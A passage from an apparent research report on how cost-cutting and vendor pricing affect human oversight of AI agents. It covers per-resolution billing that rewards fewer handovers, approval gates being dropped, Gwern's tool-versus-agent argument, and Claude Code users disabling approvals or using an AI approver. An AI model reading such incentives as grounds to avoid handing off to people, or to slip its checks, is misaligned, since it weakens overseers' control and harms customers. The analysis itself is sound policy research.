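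This could happen at the refund desk, which spent about $66,700 a month on wages before it had an agent. Suppose the agent costs $40,000 a month and the vendor said it would need no supervision, so the shop expects to save $26,700 a month. The shop then decides to have staff review every case, which costs $20,000 a month and uses up three quarters of the expected saving. When the contract comes up for renewal, the finance director asks why the desk still employs three people.

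An audit that counted only wages would miss the $14,000 a month in losses that those reviews prevent, as well as the cheaper option of reviewing only the risky cases. The vendor still has to respond to the customer's complaint. It could make each review quicker, help the shop choose which cases to review, or encourage it to stop reviewing altogether. Gartner advises vendors to build a new relationship with customers after the sale and to use measures that "redefine ROI in your favor" (return on investment). In other words, the vendor should change how the customer judges the product, which it could do without removing any checkpoints.

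This is the clearest sign that hopes of cutting staff enter the relationship between buyers and vendors, and that buyers treat oversight as a cost to set against those hopes. It is a warning from analysts who sell their advice to vendors, so it is weaker evidence than a count of cancelled contracts. It also concerns customers who were disappointed because the promise was false. A vendor that had promised seven fewer posts instead of ten might have had no trouble. (Charging for each resolved query is another way to tie the vendor's income to what the agent achieves.)

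Nine days later, Gartner (2026) made a forecast that seems to point the other way. It expects that by 2028 more than half of enterprises will stop paying for assistive AI, such as copilots that advise an employee, and will prefer systems that commit to finishing a piece of work. It expects this change first in work with many approvals and tight deadlines, where an agent could act without waiting for approval. People would become "Agent Stewards" who supervise results instead of doing the tasks.

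The forecast and the warning are compatible if other controls replace the approval gates. Gartner describes agents that act within limits set by company policy and by the permissions attached to their identity. At the refund desk, the system would block refunds above $200 instead of sending them to someone for approval. Whether this counts as less oversight depends on how well the limits match the risks and whether anyone has time to monitor refund totals.

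In research by Deloitte (2026), 61% of executives expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans providing oversight, and 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation alone. These views are compatible, but neither makes clear how much humans would be involved. "Oversight" could mean a team that investigates every unusual payment or one person monitoring forty dashboards.

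Gartner's forecast also emphasises the delay while a decision waits for someone's approval, a reason for dropping approvals that has little to do with wages. A customer who has to wait until Monday for a refund is unhappy even if the employee who approves it costs the shop nothing extra. Where speed is the main attraction, even a company with no plan to cut staff would remove the approval step.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

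Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the best known of the companies that cut their customer service staff early and publicly. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. That figure estimates how much work the assistant did, not how many people lost their jobs, but it has since become attached to layoffs. For example, the headline of Chum (2026) is *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, Polish for "Klarna laid off 700 employees".

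Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the company's workforce had fallen by about 40%. He attributed this partly to investment in AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026). AI's effect is hard to isolate because a company that stops hiring shrinks anyway.

That same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Chum similarly concludes that the company still needed experts for complicated cases. Klarna still pursued AI, and on 17 November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds products and buys them for the customer, according to its *From returns to restaurant bookings*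 (2026).

Klarna's reversal mainly concerns handovers from the AI to staff, though it is often described as a return of human oversight. A customer with a difficult problem can now reach a person, but that doesn't mean anyone reviews the answers the AI gives to everybody else. A company can rehire people to take the calls its agent can't handle and still let the agent close every routine case unchecked.

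Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In 2025 it decided to remove 45 customer service jobs as it made more use of AI, but later called the decision an error. The bank had said that a new voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. On the union's account, the bank had overestimated how much work the bot could take over. The affected employees again dealt with customers rather than checking the bot's work.

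The bank still cut jobs elsewhere after this episode. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) describes about 300 cuts early in 2026, 176 in technology and engineering in July, and 172 more in technology in September. The union put the year's total at more than 1,000. The bank said that over 500 people whose roles it had cut had moved to other jobs inside the company, which puts the number of people who left well below the number of roles cut. It has also started a $90 million programme to retrain staff.

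It is uncertain how much AI contributed to these cuts. The union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. In July, when iTnews published *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*, it was also reporting that the bank would extend an AI "orchestration agent" beyond its retail business. The bank may have learned to be more careful about call centres, or it may only have moved its cuts to departments where customers do not notice them straight away.

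By November 2026, job cuts at the big Australian banks had become a political issue. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) previews two days of parliamentary hearings with the heads of the four largest banks. A union estimated that more than 10,000 banking jobs had been lost in two years, many of them moved abroad or replaced by AI. Ed Husic, who chairs the committee, had criticised National Australia Bank for including risk and compliance staff among 1,500 planned cuts. He also wondered whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences.

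Risk and compliance staff matter more for oversight than the 45 people in the call centre, because their job is to check the bank's decisions. If an AI system takes over part of the lending process while the bank shrinks its compliance team, the checking could get worse even if every approval setting in the software stays the same. The bank postponed the cuts until late January, so nobody yet knows their effect. It may have had reasons for them other than AI.

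Salesforce uses the same AI agents that it sells to other companies. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the agents had helped the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of these employees into other work, such as sales. The smaller team helps Salesforce advertise its agents, so Benioff had good reason to credit them. Klarna had less to gain from admitting that its service had got worse, which makes its account more credible on that point.

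These are famous cases, and journalists look for dramatic ones. A company that replaced a third of its support team without trouble, or one that never cut anyone, would make a dull story. The three companies show that a reversal is possible and give some idea of why it happens, but they don't show how common it is.

### Does experience change the second purchase?

A disappointed buyer might ask for more human involvement when it next buys or renews an agent. In February, Gartner (2026) forecast that half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI would hire staff for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It added that general economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. Eight months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. In the accompanying poll,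 95% of 163 service leaders intended to keep human agents.

Neither forecast is evidence of what buyers have done. The February one will also be hard to check, because if a company dismisses "service representatives" and later hires "AI quality specialists", someone has to decide whether the work is similar. In the October 2025 survey, 42% of organisations were already hiring for new AI-focused jobs. Some of those new employees may well review agents' work, in which case the company would have replaced the people who used to do that work with people who check it.

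McKinsey's figures suggest that disappointment hasn't lowered expectations. After a year in which fewer than half of the predicted reductions happened, the share of respondents expecting AI to shrink their workforce rose from 32% to 39%. They may be right this time, because the agents have improved. Either way, a vendor negotiating a renewal in late 2026 is likely to meet a customer who still hopes for a smaller team.

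Gartner (2026) predicts that more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending by 2028, and its analyst Kathy Ross says that most underestimate the talent they need to make AI work. If the prediction is right, buyers will spend more on their second purchase than on their first and will be under more pressure to show that it pays. In the refund desk example, the finance director would ask more insistently about the three reviewers if the agent cost $80,000 a month.

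Buyers also accept less review after good experiences with an agent. Among G2's interviewees, 72% built trust by testing an agent in a pilot before wider use, and 55% moved to reviewing only exceptions or samples once it had proved reliable. The wish to cut staff may make these companies want to relax checks sooner, but they describe reliability as the condition for doing so. This roughly fits the cost rule, since a lower error rate reduces the value of each review.

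How well this works depends on what the buyer notices, and a short pilot can easily miss rare, expensive errors. Klarna noticed a decline in quality, and a union publicly disputed Commonwealth Bank's figures. A buyer whose customers complain less, or whose employees have no union, could take much longer to find out that it removed a check too early.

Some companies will build their own software instead of making a second purchase. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. A shop that builds its own refund agent doesn't have to press a vendor for fewer approval steps. Its engineers decide whether to include an approve button, and they work for the managers who want a smaller team.

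## Do vendors' prices and sales pitches reward removing people?

A vendor that charges for each resolved case usually earns nothing when its AI agent passes the case to a person, so it has a financial reason to avoid handovers. If it instead charges for each employee who uses its software, it has a reason to want customers to keep their staff. Salesforce sells its agents in both ways and in two others, at the prices listed in its *Agentforce Pricing*.

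| What Salesforce charges for | Price | If the agent finishes the case | If it hands the case to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee who uses the agent | $125 a month | Nothing extra | Nothing extra, but the employee still needs a licence |
| Each conversation | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Each action, such as finding an order | $0.10 | $0.10 for every action | $0.10 for every action before the handover |
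| Each resolution | $2 | $2 | Usually nothing |

With a flat price per conversation, the vendor earns the same however long the agent tries, and it saves on computing if the agent gives up early. With a price per action, it earns more if the agent tries several things before giving up. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes similar problems with other common ways of charging: a price per token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes) can reward wordy agents, and a flat subscription can reward cheap, mediocre work.

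Intercom decided against charging per user for its customer service agent, Fin. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, explains in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that a customer with 1,000 service employees might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would earn less as Fin improved. Intercom also considered charging per conversation, but in early 2023 customers were reluctant to pay for something that might not work, so it chose to charge only for resolved queries. Buyers' doubts about reliability therefore helped to create a pricing model that now gives Intercom a reason to limit handovers to human staff.

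Outcome-based pricing is still unusual outside customer service. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public pricing pages of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's list of leading AI firms in September 2026. Of 52 products, 23 had no public price and only one, from the customer service company Sierra, had an outcome-based price. The most common arrangement was a subscription with a usage limit. Gupta also looked at nine products with distinctive pricing. The three that charged for outcomes all handled customer service, where the vendor and the buyer can both see whether a customer asked for more help.

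Private contracts may differ. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites the firm's own survey of 830 people who make decisions about business software, in which 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing. Even so, most vendors of coding or research agents probably don't lose a fee when a person steps in.

### The vendor's handover rule

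Suppose a vendor earns a price π for each case its agent resolves correctly, pays a penalty *k* for each one it gets wrong, and earns a fee *h* if it hands the case over instead. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, the vendor earns more by attempting the case when

*p*·π − (1 − *p*)·*k* > *h*

which is the same as

*p* > (*k* + *h*) / (π + *k*)

| Contract | Price π | Penalty *k* | Handover fee *h* | The vendor gains by attempting when *p* is above |
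|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | $1.50 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Price and penalty | $1.50 | $6.00 | $0 | 0.80 |
| Price, penalty and handover fee | $1.50 | $6.00 | $0.50 | about 0.87 |

If the contract sets a price but no penalty for errors, the vendor always gains by letting the agent try a case, however unlikely the agent is to get it right. The shop can lose money as a result. At the refund desk, an employee who takes over a case spends ten minutes on it, which costs $6.67 in wages, while a wrong refund costs the shop $50. Letting an agent with a 30% chance of being right handle the case would save the shop the $6.67 but cost it an average of $35 in errors.

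If the employee always gets the case right, an attempt by the agent saves money for the shop and the vendor together only when (1 − *p*) × $50 is less than $6.67, which means *p* must be above about 0.87. The third contract happens to give the vendor this threshold. Counting the customers' own losses of $50 per error would raise the right threshold to about 0.93. Because the $6 penalty is much smaller than the damage from an error, the vendor still gains too little from making the agent more accurate.

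Real vendors are more cautious than the first row suggests. If each attempt costs 20 cents in computing, a vendor with no penalty should skip cases where *p* is below about 0.13. The risk of losing a customer also acts as a penalty. If a contract is worth $120,000 to the vendor and each wrong answer raises the chance of losing it by one in 20,000, the expected loss is $6 per error, as in the second contract. The expected loss is much smaller for a vendor whose customers rarely notice mistakes or can't easily switch.

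*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which an employee decides whether to approve an AI agent's work. In the paper's model, the employee checks as carefully as is best for everyone if the expected fine for approving a defect equals the damage it causes. If each defect does $100 of damage and auditors catch one in five, the fine has to be $500. Few employees could pay that, and few vendors would accept it on a product that earns them $1.50 a case.

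### When a customer's silence counts as success

The handover rule depends on knowing whether the agent was right. Vendors infer this mostly from what the customer does next, but a customer who has given up often does the same thing as one who is satisfied.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | The customer asks for a person | The customer says nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | No charge | Charged if Fin had given an answer |
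| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2.00, depending on commitment | No charge | Charged after 72 hours if an AI model judges the request resolved |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | Usually no charge | Charged after two hours of chat or ten minutes by phone |
| Sierra | Not public | Usually no charge | Depends on the contract |

Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom charges 99 cents for an "assumed resolution" when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer without requesting more help. Intercom charges nothing if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, so it earns more when Fin fails to detect the frustration. Intercom can also charge when the customer asks for a person. If the business has set Fin to collect information before the transfer and the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved.

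The rule for phone calls is looser still. Intercom counts a call as resolved if Fin has given at least one relevant answer and the call then disconnects for any reason, which could include the caller's phone battery dying.

Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved only if it has at least two turns and the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, asked the company whether it would charge for a customer who closed the browser tab and went to a competitor. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive, replied that the company cannot see why a customer leaves and judges only what happens in the conversation. Under the rules he described, that customer's conversation counts as resolved once the session times out.

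As an extra safeguard, since May 2026 Zendesk has waited 72 hours and then used a language model to check the conversation for whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk doesn't charge if the conversation fails this check. The check should catch an obviously irrelevant answer, but it is less likely to catch a confident promise of a refund that never arrives, because the transcript would look fine.

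TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the source of the Zendesk prices, quotes analyst Craig Durr, who points out that the company choosing the measure of success also sends the invoice. Any penalty in the contract is also weaker when customers don't report errors. Suppose 40% of customers who get a wrong answer leave without complaining, and the vendor collects its $1.50 for each of them. If the vendor pays a $6 penalty for each reported error, it gains by attempting any case where *p*, the chance of a correct answer, is above 0.67, instead of 0.80.

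### Contract terms that make handovers less costly

Some terms work against the incentive to remove people. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Zendesk waits 72 hours before charging, which gives customers time to come back. Salesforce does not charge when a customer gives negative feedback, which works like a small satisfaction target for each case. These terms remove the vendor's fee for a bad answer but add no penalty, so *k* stays at zero unless the buyer negotiates a penalty or threatens to leave.

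Intercom went further in March 2026, when it began to charge for some handovers. A business can write a "Procedure", a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends by passing the customer to an employee. For example, Fin might verify a customer's identity, gather details of a disputed payment and then transfer the case to the billing team. Intercom charges 99 cents for this kind of handover, the same as for a resolution. This makes *h* equal to π in the handover rule, so the vendor can't earn more by having the agent finish the case alone.

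This solves a problem Durr describes, where the vendor earns nothing when its agent does the groundwork and cuts an employee's work from fifteen minutes to two. But it makes human involvement more expensive for the buyer, who now pays both the vendor and the employee. If the refund desk planned a handover for its 2,000 risky cases, it would pay Intercom $1,980 a month on top of wages.

The charge also depends on where the business writes the instruction. If the shop's refund Procedure tells Fin to hand every refund above $200 to a person, the shop pays 99 cents each time. If the shop instead writes a general escalation rule for the whole workspace, the handover is free, because Intercom treats it as a safety net. A shop that knows this can keep its human check without paying extra, but Intercom then earns nothing from those cases and again has a reason to prefer fewer of them.

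These terms apply to handovers, not approval gates. If an employee approves a refund in the payment system and Fin then tells the customer that the money is on its way, the conversation can end without a handover, and Intercom could still collect its usual fee. Salesforce promised in its launch announcement to charge only when the agent resolves an issue "autonomously, start to finish", which leaves it unclear whether a refund that someone had to approve would count. Durr advises buyers to test a vendor's definitions on real cases before signing, including one that the AI completes with human approval.

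### Does the price change how often agents hand over?

No published study seems to have compared an AI agent's handover rate before and after a price change, or under two kinds of contract. Vendors could easily do this. Intercom could check whether planned handovers became more common after March 2026, and Salesforce could compare customers who pay per conversation with those who pay per resolution. Customers choose their own contracts, though, so those who pay per resolution may have easier questions.

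The evidence about people is better. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada model how call-centre employees decide when to transfer a customer. A change in pay at an American bank's call centre inspired the model, which they tested in an online experiment. Participants earned a bonus for each request they resolved, and some paid a penalty for each transfer. As the model predicted, they responded to the incentives, but those who faced a penalty transferred disproportionately few customers, keeping cases even when transferring them would have paid better.

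A vendor that loses its fee at every handover is in a similar position. Unless someone has trained the AI agent on what the vendor earns, the price can affect the agent's behaviour only through the vendor's staff, who choose the training data, default settings and targets. O'Reilly told Stripe that the entire company was "focused on driving resolution rates" because of the pricing. That focus could lead to better answers, which would reduce handovers without harming anyone, or to an agent that is slow to hand customers over to a person. Either could raise the resolution rate, so a higher rate doesn't distinguish between them.

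Xu and colleagues used language models to simulate employees supervising AI agents. They told some of these simulated employees to keep the agent working and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of software repairs, the second group used less than half as many tokens and succeeded almost as often overall (48.2% against 48.8%). On the hardest repairs, however, the second group succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for the first, because stopping early cut off useful revisions. Because the simulated employees were following instructions, the experiment shows what each way of working would produce, but not whether paying for outcomes would lead anyone to adopt either.

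If pricing does delay handovers, customers may suffer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When the AI agent handed over chats because they were beyond its abilities, customers were about as satisfied as those served by humans throughout. When the handover came only after a monitoring system detected frustration or scepticism, ratings fell by 0.93 points and more customers had to try again. Ratings fell by 0.52 points when employees stepped in on their own initiative. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, so the timing of the handover probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but an agent that waits for signs of frustration is still likely to hand over too late.

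Some vendors charge in ways that don't reward removing people. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for universities and colleges. Its clients pay for engineers to train the chatbot, not for each resolved request, so BlackBeltHelp loses no fee when the chatbot transfers a student to a person. In the paper's model, adding a chatbot did not necessarily reduce the number of staff. Sometimes the best use of the chatbot was to let employees spend longer on each customer.

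### Selling into the wage budget

Vendors' sales pitches often compare their agents with employees. When Salesforce (2025) introduced its price per action, it promised customers "limitless digital labor capacity". Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* describes the later price per resolution as a way to show a return by comparing the cost of digital and human labour. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* suggests that buyers ask older vendors that charge per user how much the bill for those users will shrink. Sierra says the bill should shrink significantly if the agent works, which amounts to telling buyers to expect fewer staff.

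A few companies are blunter. In 2024 Artisan, a start-up that sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Artisan itself kept hiring people, so the slogan was probably meant more to attract attention than to describe what the product could do.

Investors like this approach because companies usually spend far more on wages than on software. The refund desk's ten employees cost about $66,700 a month. A vendor charging $125 per user could earn $1,250 a month from them. If its agent resolved 7,000 of the desk's 10,000 cases at $1.50 each, the vendor would earn $10,500, more than eight times as much. The shop would still save about $36,000 after the fee. Sacra's *Per-Resolution Pricing Aligns Incentives*, written for investors in private companies, describes this as turning a software sale into a "labor replacement sale". Sacra's *Outcome-Based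 Pricing Shrinks Support Teams* puts the price of a resolution at $0.99 to $1.50 for an AI agent and roughly $10 to $15 for a person.

These figures often overstate the saving. Agents tend to resolve the easy cases, which took employees the least time, so the buyer saves less on each than the average of $10 to $15. A company that automates 70% of its cases may also still need more than 30% of its staff to handle the harder ones that remain.

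Intercom expects customers to cut staff and has written its contracts to allow for this. O'Reilly explains that some customers had bought too many user licences and too few resolutions, then found within months that they needed fewer people than they had planned. Intercom now lets them move the money from licences to resolutions. This makes it easier to cut staff after buying Fin, Intercom's agent, but these customers had expected to keep more people, so they did not buy it with those cuts in mind.

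A vendor can promise to replace staff and still leave human checks in place. At the refund desk, for example, three of the ten employees could stay to review every case. But if the vendor promises that no supervision will be necessary, as in Gartner's warning about renewals, the buyer has no budget for reviewers.

### Did vendors want autonomy before buyers did?

The largest AI developers aimed to automate most work well before companies could buy useful agents. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission was to make sure that such systems benefit everyone, and it planned to try to build them itself. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, aims more directly to automate all work. Buyers did not ask for either goal, so their wish to cut staff cannot have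 been the original motive. That wish may still explain why investors expect these ambitions to be profitable.

In this respect AI developers resemble the MIT engineers who promoted numerical control to reluctant manufacturers. But the engineers had the Air Force as a paying customer, while AI developers depend on private investors, who eventually need ordinary companies to buy the product. Developers can therefore stay ahead of buyers' demand for some years, but not indefinitely.

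The best-known argument that AI systems would become autonomous regardless of anyone's plans is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Some people had proposed building only "tool" AIs, which analyse and advise but leave every action to a person, because these seemed safer. Gwern gave two reasons why agents would outcompete them.

The first reason is economic. A person who has to read and approve each suggestion is slow and expensive, and can't keep up with a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. In high-speed share trading, for example, a firm that waited for human approval would lose trades to firms that did not. Users would therefore hand over more and more decisions until the tool became an agent. The second reason is that agents should become more capable than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run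 experiments, decide how long to work on a problem and see the results of its own mistakes, while a tool has to wait for a person to do these things.

Recent progress supports the second reason. A coding agent that can run the software it writes finds and fixes its own errors, whereas a system that only suggests code depends on a programmer to report what went wrong. Even buyers with no wages to save would want the more capable system.

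But Gwern's argument works better for the steps within a task than for the last check before something irreversible. An agent handling refunds can search orders, compare policies and draft a decision without anyone's approval, and so gain nearly all the advantages Gwern describes. Requiring approval only before the payment takes three minutes of an employee's time. The shop might lose some customers if competitors pay refunds instantly, but most shops do not compete on refund speed. Gwern's economic reason is strongest where speed decides who wins, and weakest where errors are expensive or the law requires a person. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 mostly had a person step in within ten steps, so competition had not yet forced them to let agents run for long.

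### What workers want and what start-ups build

If vendors followed workers' wishes, start-ups would concentrate on the tasks workers want to give up. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford University in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers, from a US government database of jobs. Workers rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take it over. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current agents could do the same tasks.

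Workers leaned toward automating 46.1% of the tasks, rating them above 3 on average. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers strongly favored automation for only about 7% of tasks, which averaged 4 or more. Among the workers who expressed worries about AI, 45% said they did not trust its accuracy or reliability, and 23% mentioned losing their job to it.

The survey also included a Human Agency Scale from H1 to H5. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to perform best. At H3 the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it needs a person throughout. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought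 necessary.

Shao and colleagues treat these answers as showing how involved workers want to be. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers may reflect what they believed AI could do in early 2025 as much as what they wanted. If so, some of the gap between workers and experts would close as workers saw better agents. Workers might also overstate how much a task needs them because they worry about their jobs.

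To compare these wishes with what companies were building, the researchers divided the tasks into four groups:

| | Experts think AI can do it | Experts think AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| **Workers don't want it automated** | "Red light" | Low priority |

They then used a language model to match descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, with the tasks those companies might automate. Of the matches, 41.0% were with tasks in the bottom row, which workers did not want automated.

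That is weaker evidence that start-ups ignore workers than it looks. The average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between the four groups, so start-ups were neither seeking out nor avoiding the tasks workers wanted to keep. Most of the matches were in software development and business analysis, which founders know well. In software, a program can often check the result, which makes automation easier to sell whatever workers think of it.

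The audit also can't show whether the start-ups' products keep people involved. A company matched to a "red light" task might sell an agent that replaces the worker or one that drafts a document for the worker to correct. Y Combinator's start-ups also sell mostly to managers, whose wishes Shao and colleagues did not survey. A clerk who wants to hand off typing case notes but keep deciding on refunds can influence the product only if the manager who buys it asks for the same thing.

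## How much autonomy do today's agents have, and who sets it?

The autonomy of AI agents varies widely between types of product, and in business software the customer usually sets it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It rates autonomy on five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work (level 1) to an observer who only watches (level 5).

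| Type of product | Number | Usual level | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Between messages, and before some actions |
| Browser agents, which operate websites for the user | 5 | 4–5 | Often only before a login or payment, sometimes not at all |
| Business platforms, while an employee sets up an agent | 13 | 1–2 | Throughout |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | 3–5 | Where the customer has asked for it |

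Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. The level of autonomy can vary within one product: an ordinary chat is at level 1, while a "deep research" request can reach level 5. Browser agents allow less intervention. After giving Perplexity's Comet a task, for example, a user can't easily steer it until it finishes.

Business platforms let a company assemble its own agents, often by connecting boxes on a screen. While an employee does this, the AI only helps with the design. Once the agent is in use, an event such as a new email can start it without anyone present. Employees make many decisions in advance and few while the agent is working. The low rating therefore applies to building the agent, and the high rating applies to the work it then does, such as handling refunds.

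HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has a platform of this kind called Breeze. Whoever creates a Breeze agent chooses whether its actions need approval, and the default is to require it. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues put these agents at level 5. They also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent while it runs, although it can do only limited damage because it works mostly with the company's own databases and tools.

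Platforms have a practical reason to treat automatic agents differently. An employee who asks an agent to change an order is at the screen and can click "approve", but when an agent starts at 3 a.m., nobody is there to approve the change. The platform could queue the request until morning, as Stripe queues refunds that need a reviewer. That would keep the human check, but the customer would have to wait and the company would need someone to review the queue.

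### Vendors that leave safeguards to the customer

Business platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce's Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms had documented protections that customers could set up, but no documented isolated environment to contain an agent's mistakes. Consumer products more often had protections built in.

This division of work is partly sensible. HubSpot can't know whether a customer will use an agent to tidy up addresses or to cancel contracts, so it can't tell which actions are risky. The customer can, but can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls.

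A vendor doesn't have to remove human checks to please buyers who want fewer staff, because it can sell the same product to a cautious bank and to a shop that wants to close its refund desk, and let each choose its settings. Makers of computer controls for machine tools did much the same when they let each factory decide whether operators could edit programs. The vendor still influences how much human checking takes place through the default settings, because some customers will never change them.

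The Index is better evidence of what these products allow than of how companies use them. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections. For business platforms, the researchers rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so a platform at level 5 may have many customers who approve everything their agents do. The Index also excludes agents below level 2, which have little or no autonomy, and specialised ones, such as agents that can only write code. Its criteria have changed since the 2024 edition, so comparing the two editions wouldn't show whether autonomy is rising.

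### Developers who stop approving actions

Usage records show how much autonomy people give agents when they can change the settings. The best records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. During the period covered by Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

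Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but some of the change may come from who the experienced users are. The data on automatic approval covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. In about a third of cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received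 enough help to continue alone. Although automatic approval and interruption both become more common with experience, the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

Still, the study shows that approval steps can disappear without a wish to replace staff. These developers gave up checks on their own work and saved their own time. The cost rule for reviews applies to them too, with the value of a developer's time in place of a reviewer's wage. Some probably had employers who wanted more output from fewer people, which the study couldn't detect, but a developer without such an employer also has reason to drop the approval steps.

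People may have given the agent even more freedom when no wages were involved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that users may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. But the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the change equally well.

Better models don't seem to be the whole explanation either. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though a typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds. If capability alone had caused the increase, the length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model, but it rose smoothly. This is only moderate evidence, because a gradual switch to each new model could also produce a smooth rise. Capability probably contributed, since the agent's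 success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Claude Code is one product for one kind of work, so Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving each of many steps is less practical. Claude made these judgements from the text around each action and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as an upper bound. But Anthropic couldn't see whether customers had people review the results later, and such reviews would raise the true figure.

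"Involved in some way" could also mean only that someone wrote the instructions, so the figure is a poor measure of approval gates. It is also weak evidence about jobs like the refund desk, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and only a few per cent were in customer service.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. This is at the upper end of the range most teams reported to Pan and colleagues in 2025, although an action in one study may not equal a step in the other.

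People who knew more about the subject delegated more. An expert's message set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts seem to give instructions that the agent can follow for longer. This suggests that caution about the agent isn't the main reason for low autonomy, since experts know what can go wrong and might therefore be expected to delegate less.

### Replacing the person who approves

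In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an optional auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that until then the default was to ask the user before every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. They could turn off all the checks, but only with a setting that has "dangerously" in its name.

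Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a response to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of requests. The system works in stages:

1. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without any review.
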